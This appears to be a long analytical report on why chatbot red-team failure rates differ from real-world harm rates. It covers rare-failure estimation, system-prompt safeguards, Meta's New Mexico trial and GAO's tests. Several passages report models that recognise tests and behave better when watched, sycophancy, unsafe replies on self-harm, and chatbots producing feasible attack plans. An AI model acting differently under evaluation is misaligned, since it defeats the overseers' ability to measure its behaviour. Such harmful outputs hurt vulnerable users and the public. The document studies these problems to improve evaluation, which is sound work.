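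To better estimate rare failures, two projects use a version of the model with weaker safety training, in which harmful answers are common enough to study. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses samples from the unsafe version to calculate how often the safe one would give a harmful answer to the same request. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, tested a related technique on a small model and needed about a thirtieth of the usual number of attempts. These methods can estimate *f* in the prevalence formula when it is tiny, but a developer would still need to know *w*, the share of users' messages that are of the relevant kind.

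Outsiders also can't see a company's private conversations, so the study tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built it by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their chats published. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside researcher could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common, but it would be a weak basis for disputing a company's own figures. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because the conversations come from ChatGPT.

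### Models that recognise a test

Another possible advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model may not detect that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate.

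Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 many finished conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question.

A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions that someone might be testing its alignment. They found them in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge.

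These results are weak evidence of how often chatbots recognise content red teaming, because the conventional tests in the comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming and mathematics, and none tried to draw out forbidden content. OpenAI says that many of its own tests come from real traffic and don't have the problem of being recognised as tests. The study didn't examine well-known jailbreaks, which might be easy to recognise as tests, or testers who write like unhappy teenagers, who might be very hard to tell from real ones.

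Newer models may also be better at recognizing simulations. In September, OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra for programming work inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the real work on which the simulation was based, which several models had done. OpenAI puts more weight on a different check, in which a model had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfectly realistic. Awareness may be lower in simulated chats, which are easier to imitate than programming sessions because no model has to simulate files and websites.

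Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran conventional alignment tests on Astra and found that it expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Conversations with people in distress

For some subjects, developers have published estimates of how often users bring them up, which is the *w* in the formula. The best known are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year:

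| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures are not fully comparable, because the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the percentages correspond to about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people may appear in more than one group.

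These are counts of users who may be in trouble, and ChatGPT may have answered most of them well. OpenAI also warns that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot. It says recent changes reduced unsatisfactory responses on these subjects by 65% to 80%, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many remained. Even clinicians rating the same answers agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

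The deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues later supplied some of the missing rates. It found that in March 2026, 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, 5.2 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. In July, OpenAI forecast that unacceptable responses on mental health would fall from about 30 per 100,000 with GPT-5.5 to 20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.5 figure is roughly six times the 5.2 for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed its method in between, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was worse.

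A low overall rate of unsafe responses can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If all 3.7 unsafe responses per 100,000 were answers to such messages, ChatGPT would have failed on about 7% of them. This is a rough calculation, and the real share could be quite different because the two figures come from different months and models and rely on different definitions.

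A model can also do worse in tests without appearing to do worse in real use. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the versions it released in August, reports new results from simulated conversations about self-harm. The new GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 9.9% of its responses, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the new model in online experiments, and it said it would investigate the disparity.

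One explanation is that the simulated users behave unlike most real ones, and the new model is worse only with people who write like them. Another is that the online experiments were too small to detect the difference. If the old model gave four unsafe responses per 100,000 and the new one gave eight, an experiment with 100,000 responses from each would find a difference of about four, which could easily be chance. OpenAI didn't give the size of its experiments with the result, so readers can't tell which explanation is more likely.

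## The argument that test results do not describe users' experience

Developers often warn that the failure rates they publish do not represent typical use. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning people's conversations with the released product. It repeated the sentence in September for GPT-6 Astra. It also told readers not to treat its under-18 test results as estimates of how often the same behaviour occurs in typical use, because those tests focus on difficult cases and rare risks. OpenAI gives similar warnings about tests that do not concern forbidden content. It tested GPT-5.5 for factual errors on conversations in which users had reported mistakes, and called them "not a representative slice of all production traffic".

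Other developers make related points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that its tests of harmful requests leave out some of the finished product's safeguards. It adds that single requests are graded in a "deliberately conservative" way so that the company sees a wider variety of potential failures. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes tests of the model "with no system-level defenses".

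Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports only how the new model's automated safety scores differ from the old model's, so readers cannot mistake the figures for how often users encounter failures. However, readers also cannot tell how often the model failed the tests, since a ten-point improvement could mean the failure rate fell from 50% to 40% or from 11% to 1%.

A full version of the developers' argument has four premises:

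1. The testers chose prompts that were likely to draw violating responses.
2. Ordinary users seldom send such prompts.
3. The version that failed the test is not the version on sale, because the developer fixed the faults or cancelled the launch.
4. The product has safeguards that the test left out.

Therefore, the failure rate is not an estimate of what users experience.

A developer can't assume that all four premises hold for every result. Anthropic tested the final version of Fable 5.1, so it couldn't dismiss those failure rates by saying the model had since changed. OpenAI ran its under-18 tests on Astra with the protections for minors in place, so the objection that tests leave out such protections didn't apply.

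The conclusion is also easy to misunderstand. It means only that the failure rate in testing doesn't measure how common violations are in actual use, but many people will take it to mean that users are safe, even if the developer never says so. If a parent asks whether a chatbot is safe for a child and the company replies that the test results don't reflect users' experience, the parent will probably take that as a yes.

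### Prompts chosen to cause failures

Developers have good reason to use difficult prompts, because easy ones stop being informative. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for the same model on an old test and a harder new one. On the old test, the model had no failures in six of eight categories, including self-harm. On the new one, it failed on 9.2% of prompts in which users expressed an intention to harm themselves and 5.3% of prompts about instructions for self-harm. The harder test revealed failures that OpenAI could work on. If the public treated every failure rate as the share of real conversations that go wrong, a company could get better headlines by going back to the easy test.

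One objection to this argument is that some difficult prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI built its harder test from such conversations, so at least some of the failures involve problems that users had already brought to the chatbot.

A developer can reply that the hardest real conversations are still an unrepresentative sample, so the failure rate on them doesn't show how common such conversations are. The developer would be right about the rate, but would also be conceding that these conversations happen.

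OpenAI's descriptions of this test haven't always been clear. In 2025, both the ChatGPT agent card and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called it more challenging but said it used "conversations representative of production data". By April 2026, OpenAI was describing the conversations as representative of "challenging examples from production data". ChatGPT agent had failed on 14.6% of the test's prompts about sexual content involving minors, and a reader of the 2025 description could reasonably have thought that it failed at roughly the same rate in real conversations on the subject.

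Developers sometimes use a difficult test to estimate ordinary behaviour. In one of OpenAI's bias tests, a user gives a name that is more common among men or women and then asks for something creative, such as a fairy tale. OpenAI considered the prompts about ten times as challenging as normal traffic, so it divided the measured bias by ten and reported the result as the bias it expected in typical use. No single discount works for every test. For harassment, OpenAI's test failure rate was more than 300 times its estimate of prevalence.

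Difficult prompts can also be a useful guide to whether users' experience is improving. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that could draw a bad response. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a drop of 64%. OpenAI then gave the new model to some real users and graded a random sample of its responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two methods gave fairly similar estimates of the improvement, although the test score alone couldn't have shown how common sycophancy was. Results from tests and real use can also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI found no sign that it did worse in real ones.

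A test full of difficult prompts can exaggerate a chatbot's faults, but it can also miss some if the chatbot recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company found evidence that such awareness had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic investigated the same problem by suppressing the patterns inside Claude Opus 4.6 that are associated with being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card. Anthropic thought the model might therefore assist with misuse more often in realistic conditions than in tests. It also offered a more reassuring explanation: asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would ask it with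 real users too. Until somebody establishes which explanation is right, developers can't assume that the failure rate for a type of request will be no higher with real users than in tests.

### Rare requests and the people who send them

Most people never send a chatbot anything like a red team's prompts. They want help with things like an email or a recipe. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about one message in 2,000 showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is good evidence that such conversations are a small part of ordinary use.

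A small share of a chatbot's many users can still be a lot of people, and they may be the ones who most need a good answer. For example, a 16-year-old boy who talks to a chatbot most nights might go, over several weeks, from complaining about school to saying that his family would be better off without him. He isn't trying to trick the chatbot, as red teamers often do.

Suppose the chatbot has 20 million users a week, who send a billion messages. One user in 1,000 is in a crisis like the boy's and sends ten messages about it. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of those messages and to no others. That makes 10,000 harmful answers among a billion messages, so the prevalence is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

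If each of the boy's ten messages has an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, his chance of getting at least one that week is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. At that rate, about 8,000 of the 20,000 people in crisis would get at least one. The failures would probably be concentrated in certain conversations, so fewer people would be affected, but each would get more harmful answers. Even if every affected person got harmful answers to all ten messages, 1,000 people would be affected every week.

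Both figures are correct, but the 0.001% is an average over 20 million people, almost none of whom were at risk from this fault. A restaurant can't reassure a customer with a peanut allergy by saying that the average diner doesn't react to its food. The average also gives every violating response the same weight, so an insult to a bored adult counts as much as a reply that agrees with the boy about his family.

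The premise that ordinary users seldom send such prompts is true if "ordinary" means "typical", and the boy is not an ordinary user in that sense. But he is ordinary in the sense that he was not trying to break the chatbot, and so are the thousands of other people who write to chatbots in distress. When a company makes this claim, readers may think it means that only hackers and journalists send such prompts. That is fair for an elaborate jailbreak, but not for a conversation about despair.

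Developers could reply that they need an average to decide some things, such as whether last month's update made the chatbot better or worse overall. They could also point out that problems like the boy's are hard to measure. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that emotional dependency and distress were especially hard to measure, partly because "while their importance is high, their prevalence currently appears to be low".

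In the invented example, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about 20 from people in crisis, and the chatbot would give a harmful answer to only one of them on average. An evaluator could easily find none. To learn how the chatbot responds to people like the boy, the developer has to collect or simulate many conversations like his, which gives a failure rate on difficult prompts. For him, this rate may be more useful than the share of all messages that get harmful answers.

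Test results are only a rough guide to what a particular user will experience. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 broke the company's policy in 6.3% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, but a real teenager might be easier to help, or harder because he hides what he means. OpenAI is right to warn against treating its under-18 results as estimates for "typical production use", but a parent worried about a child in crisis wants to know how the chatbot would respond in that crisis.

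### Tested versions and released versions

The argument for discounting a test result is strongest when the company cancels the launch. If a company tests a chatbot, dislikes the results and never releases it, no customer has experienced that product's faults. The company can also fairly say that the testing served its purpose.

If a company cancels a chatbot before launch, nobody uses it, but the test results may still be relevant to the company's other products. A released chatbot that uses the same model, or learned from the same training examples, may have the same fault. The company would have to test that chatbot to find out.

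More often, the developer repairs the chatbot and releases it. Meta reports that outside testers found "a handful of valid jailbreaks" in Muse Spark, and that it patched most of them in Meta AI, its public assistant, before launch. A failure rate measured before those patches would presumably overstate the rate in the released product, though not all of the jailbreaks had been patched.

A fix may also work only for requests that resemble the testers', as in the wrestling example. A chatbot that learned from a tester's imitation of the boy might still miss his despair if he expresses it in slang or jokes.

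A developer that says it has fixed a fault needs results from the released version, on new conversations as well as the old ones. This is a reasonable demand because developers already do it for some faults. OpenAI checked GPT-5 for sycophancy with real users, and Anthropic tested the final version of Fable 5.1, though without all of the product's safeguards. Without a retest, readers can conclude only that the old failure rate may be out of date. It is probably too high if the repairs worked, but an update can also introduce new faults.

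An old test can also become more relevant when a product changes. In April 2026, Meta reported that Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful requests on AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. Meta called its tests of such behaviour "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system". Most of them assumed that an attacker could work through outside tools connected to a user's account, and Meta AI didn't yet allow such connections.

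When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, it wrote that the same assumption "applies to the current deployment setting". April's reason for discounting the tests and treating the risk as hypothetical had lasted less than three months. In Meta's tests, the new model complied with 3.4% of harmful requests on a verified subset of AgentHarm. This is much lower than the earlier rate, although the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the set of tasks had changed.

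### Safeguards outside the model

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 are the best evidence that testing a model without a system prompt can greatly overstate what customers see. Anthropic ran the same tests with the system prompt from claude.ai and without any system prompt. The tests without one used the API, which lets other companies build the model into their software. For the longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's personality, goals and tactics, and another Claude model played that user.

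| Test | Failure rate, bare model | Failure rate, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Single requests about suicide and self-harm | 0.70% | 0% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | 40% | 6% |
| Conversations about child safety | 16% | 0% |
| Conversations about election integrity | 10% | 12% |

A conversation counts as a failure here if the model behaved inappropriately at any point, so the rates for conversations and single requests aren't directly comparable. The 40% also has a margin of error of 14 points either way. But the system prompt's effect on conversations about self-harm is too large to be chance, and it came entirely from written instructions, with no change to the model. The claude.ai figures still leave out other protections, such as automated checks during a conversation. The 40% is therefore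 far from claude.ai's actual failure rate, even for conversations like the simulated ones.

The last row shows why a developer can't assume that safeguards will help. The system prompt made no clear difference to conversations about elections, since the gap between 10% and 12% is well within the margin of error. Meta reported a similar result for requests for help with cyberattacks. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against the Muse Spark model and 8.2% of the time against the Meta AI product, so the model's figure would have been almost right for the product.

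Safeguards therefore need their own tests, on the same subjects and with the same difficult prompts. Developers may be reluctant to publish much about this because details could help attackers. Meta gives this reason for not describing all of its protections against chemical and biological misuse. That justifies keeping a filter's design secret, but publishing a failure rate for the complete product would reveal much less. Meta's report has a separate label for results from the model with its safeguards switched on.

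OpenAI has tested at least one safeguard this way. The safeguard, which OpenAI calls "safety context", combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested Astra with and without it on conversations in which no single message reveals a user's intention to commit violence or self-harm. For the boy, whose situation becomes clear only over several weeks, such a safeguard could matter more than a filter that checks one message at a time.

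Even if one product has safeguards, others that use the same model may lack them. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its new models had become worse in some ways at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt. A company that built its own app on the same model wouldn't automatically get the change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic encouraged outside developers to add comparable safeguards where users might be in distress. Meta expects safeguards to differ between apps that use Muse Spark 1.1, and it recommends adding some.

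This affects the boy in particular. Claude.ai is open only to adults, so at 16 he shouldn't be using it, although some teenagers presumably do. If he talks to Claude legitimately, it will be through another company's app. Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to adopt additional safeguards, but its test results don't show how well any given company has done so. The claude.ai failure rate of 6% doesn't apply to that app. The 40% rate doesn't either, because nearly every app adds instructions of its own. His parents would need a test of the app he uses.

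### The narrow conclusion and the broad one

The premises support the narrow conclusion well. The choice of prompts alone establishes it, and because of repairs and safeguards, the released product may have a different rate even on the same prompts. A journalist who uses a red team's results to report that a chatbot "gives harmful answers 60% of the time" has made a mistake, and the developer is right to correct it.

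The broad conclusion, that users are safe, doesn't follow. Suppose two companies each test a chatbot before launch and find a failure rate of 60%. Both sets of testers chose difficult prompts, and only one real message in 1,000 resembles them. Both companies make repairs and add a filter before release. Company A's changes work well, and its product fails on 1% of the difficult messages. Company B's changes barely work, and its product fails on 50%.

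All four premises are true of both companies, yet company A's chatbot gives 1,000 violating responses to such messages in every 100 million messages, and company B's gives 50,000. The premises therefore can't establish that either product is safe. They are reasons to stop using one number, but they don't provide a replacement.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. A descriptive claim reports what happened in a test, for example that 60 of 100 prompts drew violating responses. An inferential claim extends the result to a larger group, such as all the messages that users send. An evaluative claim adds a judgment, such as that a product is safe or that one product is safer than another. The developers' argument is a good objection to the inferential claim that the failure rate applies to ordinary use. It goes too far if developers use it to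 conclude that users are safe, because that is an evaluative claim, which needs evidence about what happens to users and a defensible standard for what counts as safe.

Some of the developers' other statements bear more directly on safety than the four premises do, because they concern how serious the failures were. Google DeepMind reviewed the content its automated tests had flagged and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". Anthropic describes a case where Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's graders flagged many responses like this even when the model was discouraging drug use. If most of a chatbot's failures are like these, there is reason to worry less about its failure rate. But outsiders usually have to take the company's word for how serious the failures were, and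 a policy expert and a frightened parent may disagree about what is egregious.

Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a failure rate as proof that many users have come to harm. If the rate doesn't show that users are safe, it doesn't show this either. In the example of the two companies, a critic who knew only the 60% figure couldn't tell which company deserved the criticism. The critic can fairly say that the fault existed when the testers found it, and that the company should be able to show what happened to the fault afterward.

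The developers' system cards mostly stick to the narrow conclusion. OpenAI's warnings are about how to read particular tables, and it has published separate estimates of prevalence. The broad conclusion is more of a danger when a company uses the same argument to answer a public accusation, as Meta did over its unreleased product, because the audience wants to know whether people are at risk.

The narrow conclusion would be true but of little use to the boy's parents, who would want to know how the released chatbot, with all its safeguards, responds to teenagers who write as he does. A company that had tested this could tell them the result. If it had not, it could truthfully say that the red team's failure rate might be wrong for their son, but it could not say by how much or be sure that the true rate was lower.

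## Meta's test results in the New Mexico trial

In February 2026, Meta used the developers' argument to answer a public accusation during a lawsuit that was originally about Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, investigators for the state of New Mexico created a profile for a fictitious 13-year-old, and adults soon flooded it with images and solicitations (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico*). The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta that December, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and designing its platforms in ways that exposed children to sexual exploitation.

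Chatbots came into the case late. *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that Meta argued its chatbot records were irrelevant. Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on November 7, 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Some of the records became public in January. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

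### The figures and Meta's reply

On February 16, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the state. As an expert witness he had access to the documents that Meta had given Torrez before the trial. One was a report on a red-team exercise, dated June 6, 2025. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* gave its results:

| Category | Failure rate |
|---|---|
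| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy said Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies almost two thirds of the time. Given how severe some of the conversations were, he said, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to".

After the story appeared, Meta said that red teaming is "specifically designed to elicit violating responses", that the results did not reflect what users experience, and that it had not launched the product. Axios then revised the story and gave it a new headline about an "unreleased Meta product". *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, NYU Tandon, still uses the original headline and doesn't mention that Meta disputes the story.

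McCoy, however, had told the court that the document showed the outcomes of a deployed product. He referred to Meta AI Studio, a tool for making personalised chatbots that Meta opened to the general public in July 2024. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether anyone outside Meta had ever used the system that failed, as well as about how to interpret a percentage.

### Which product Meta tested

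If McCoy is right, Meta had been offering AI Studio to the public for almost a year when its testers wrote the report. Teenagers might then have been exposed to these faults for seven months after the company knew about them, because Meta didn't pause their access to its AI characters until January 2026. If Meta is right, it tested a product that did badly and never offered it to anyone.

Both accounts could also be partly true, because developers often test new models or features for products already on the market. If Meta tested a new model for AI Studio and then dropped it, McCoy would be right that AI Studio was public, and Meta would be right that it never launched the version that failed. This is a guess. Settling the dispute would require comparing the version in the report with the versions Meta released, because the product name alone would not identify the version tested.

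Whether the tested product had already launched also affects what the report suggests about Meta's conduct. On the same day, McCoy told the court that Meta had released Reels, its short-video feature, and chatbot features without proper testing, according to *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026). He also said that red teaming "should definitely" take place before a launch. Meta would have followed that recommendation if the exercise was on an unlaunched product, but a first exercise eleven months after launch would be a good example of what he criticised.

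Meta's strongest point in its reply is that it didn't launch the product, but a chatbot that it did release could have had the same fault. A test of AI Studio on the same prompts would be the most useful evidence for either side. In its reply, Meta neither included such a test nor mentioned retesting the unlaunched product.

### What counted as a failure

The highest figure, 66.8%, is unlikely to be due to chance. If it is a simple share of graded responses, Meta must have graded at least 184, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 66.8%. With 123 failures in 184 responses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 73%. The other two figures could come from much smaller samples, since 7 out of 11 is 63.6% and 17 out of 31 is 54.8%. But if Meta graded at least 184 responses in one category, it probably graded more than 11 in another.

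The tested version did very badly on these prompts, but the coverage of the trial doesn't include the prompts themselves, how many attempts the testers made with each, or whether a person or a program graded the answers. All of these can greatly change a failure rate. McCoy's "almost two thirds of the time" accurately describes only the test, not ordinary use.

It is also unclear from the category names whether the testers posed as children. "Child sexual exploitation" could cover a chatbot that flirts with a tester posing as a 14-year-old, or one that plays a child in a sexual scene for an adult. Both are serious failures, but only the first involves a child using the product. The other two categories need not involve minors at all. So the three figures alone can't show how well the product protected children. They would be much better evidence of that if the testers had used teenagers'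 accounts. McCoy may have known whether they did, since he had access to the document.

It is also unclear which rules the graders applied. In June 2025, Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" still allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. If the graders followed that document, they would have passed some conversations that most parents would consider exploitative, and a stricter policy would have produced a failure rate above 66.8%. If they followed stricter rules, the published rate already counts such conversations as failures.

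In a letter to Zuckerberg dated September 8, 2025, five months before the trial, US Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked whether Meta used the standards "at any point during the red teaming process" and whether its red teamers had access to them. A clear answer would have helped the public understand what a failure meant in the June 2025 report.

Outsiders can check some of this because Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) offers a recording of the trial. The network covers only what happened in front of the jury, so the recording would leave out any arguments the lawyers made in the jury's absence about what the report was or whether jurors should see it.

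### The verdict and the judge's order

On March 24, the jury found that Meta had wilfully engaged in unfair or deceptive trade practices and counted 37,500 violations. A similar finding about unconscionable practices doubled the count, and the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, according to MLex. The total was $375 million.

Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury. On August 6, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, including $420 million for treatment. Education Week (2026) reported that Meta would appeal. In a separate data privacy case, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

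There is no evidence that the June 2025 report decided the case. The jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used "the platform" because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) describes a verdict about Meta's social media platforms. The state's summary of its main allegations, in New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), covers false safety claims, recommendation algorithms, weak age checks and addictive design, but not chatbots. Even McCoy's colleagues, in NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), single out a study of Instagram when they describe his side's evidence. The jurors did hear the chatbot figures, and these could have affected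 their view of the company.

Biedscheid gave his written reasons in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He cited McCoy only on features such as endless scrolling and notifications. He cited another expert, Brian Levine, on chatbots. Levine had testified in May about how adults and adolescents can misuse them to create sexualised interactions. Biedscheid did not mention the June report or red teaming.

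However, part of Biedscheid's reasoning bears on Meta's reply. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, but when the subject was chatbots, he wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use them as intended. He concluded that Meta should expect users, including adolescents, to use chatbots maliciously or mischievously. On this view, a company can't dismiss a failure just because the user was trying to cause it, since a teenager who coaxes a chatbot into a sexual conversation is still having one. The 66.8% figure is still not an estimate of how often this happens, and Biedscheid did not offer one.

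Meta regularly reports how common violations of its community standards are on its social networks, and its lawyers told the jury that it had been open about the risks. Biedscheid also found these reports insufficient to inform the public. One expert, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that they assess how Meta performs against its own ability to detect problems, not how common the problems really are. A developer that answers a red team's failure rate with a low prevalence figure for its chatbot should expect the same objection, because the figure leaves out violations that the grader misses.

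The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. These duties last five years, though time spent on an appeal does not count if Meta posts a bond.

Compliance will be difficult to judge. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court set no permitted failure rate and prescribed no test for the chatbots, although Meta can hardly guarantee that a chatbot will never give a prohibited answer when its answers vary at random. Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor. Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year, and the state can return to court if it thinks the company has not complied. Both will probably need red teaming to check compliance, and they could end up arguing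 over another failure rate.

### Whether courts should see test results

Testers may write less candid reports if they expect an opposing lawyer to read them. *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how Meta hired social scientists to study its effects on users, and how their findings later became evidence against it. According to Vanian, Meta had already begun to restrict its research teams after an employee, Frances Haugen, became a whistleblower. He thinks companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must now ask whether to keep funding research on how AI affects its users or to suppress it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* similarly warns company lawyers that every internal debate about features designed to hold users' attention is now potential evidence.

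Red teaming is especially vulnerable to this problem because a good red team produces alarming results. If jurors treat a failure rate of 66.8% as proof of negligence, the company with the most persistent testers will look the worst. It would probably keep testing, but it might choose easier prompts, stop calculating percentages, or report the worst findings aloud instead of in writing. Its engineers would then have poorer records for fixing the chatbot.

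So far this is mostly a prediction. In April 2026, after the verdict, Meta still published Muse Spark's poor results on harmful multi-step tasks. That is only modest reassurance, since a company chooses what to publish and can become more guarded in its internal reports at the same time.

Keeping test results out of court would not guarantee candid research either. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, has claimed that the company's legal team interfered with internal research on youth safety. The state said Meta would not consent to a subpoena for him. If he is right, Meta's lawyers were influencing what researchers could do before any jury had seen the chatbot report.

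Voluntary disclosure hadn't worked well. In 2023, Markey asked Meta whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young users, and he says the company ignored the question. When he asked again in 2025, he wrote that Meta was either "hiding the results" or not doing the research. The June report would not have fully answered him, because a red team examines what a chatbot writes, not how it affects children. His questions also didn't explicitly ask for failure rates. A senator can't easily request a specific report without knowing it exists. The public learned about these results only because the New Mexico court ordered Meta to hand over a whole class of records.

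Such records may also be hard to replace in a case about deception. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned people that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Jurors can't properly assess that defence without knowing what Meta knew. Internal documents can show which risks a company understood, how long it had understood them, and whether its leaders acted, as The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* points out.

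Testing less would also carry a legal risk. McCoy criticised Meta for releasing features without proper tests, and after Biedscheid's ruling a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the misuse of its chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires testing for the most powerful models.

The case for letting courts see test results is therefore stronger, but much depends on how courts use them. If a high failure rate alone counts against a company, developers will learn to test less rigorously. If courts instead consider what the company did in response, a developer that cancelled or fixed its product has a good defence, which includes the test report.

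Meta might have benefited from more disclosure. If its account is correct, the full report and a record of the decision not to launch could have shown that McCoy was wrong about the product. A judge could have kept the most dangerous prompts and answers sealed. Instead, the public got three percentages and two conflicting descriptions of what Meta had tested.

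## Tests of chatbots already on the market

Meta could answer the New Mexico figures by saying it had never launched the product. A developer can't say this when outsiders test a chatbot that is already public. It also can't easily object that the test left out its safeguards, because the testers face the same filters and account bans as everyone else. It can still rely on the other two of the four premises, which concern difficult prompts and the people who send them.

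How useful those two are depends on the kind of harm. Two tests published in autumn 2026, one about terrorism and one about teenagers, show why.

### Four attack plans

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, to investigate how people could misuse AI products on the market. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which it had identified as the four most used. It randomly assigned two of them to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, reports that each chatbot produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours.

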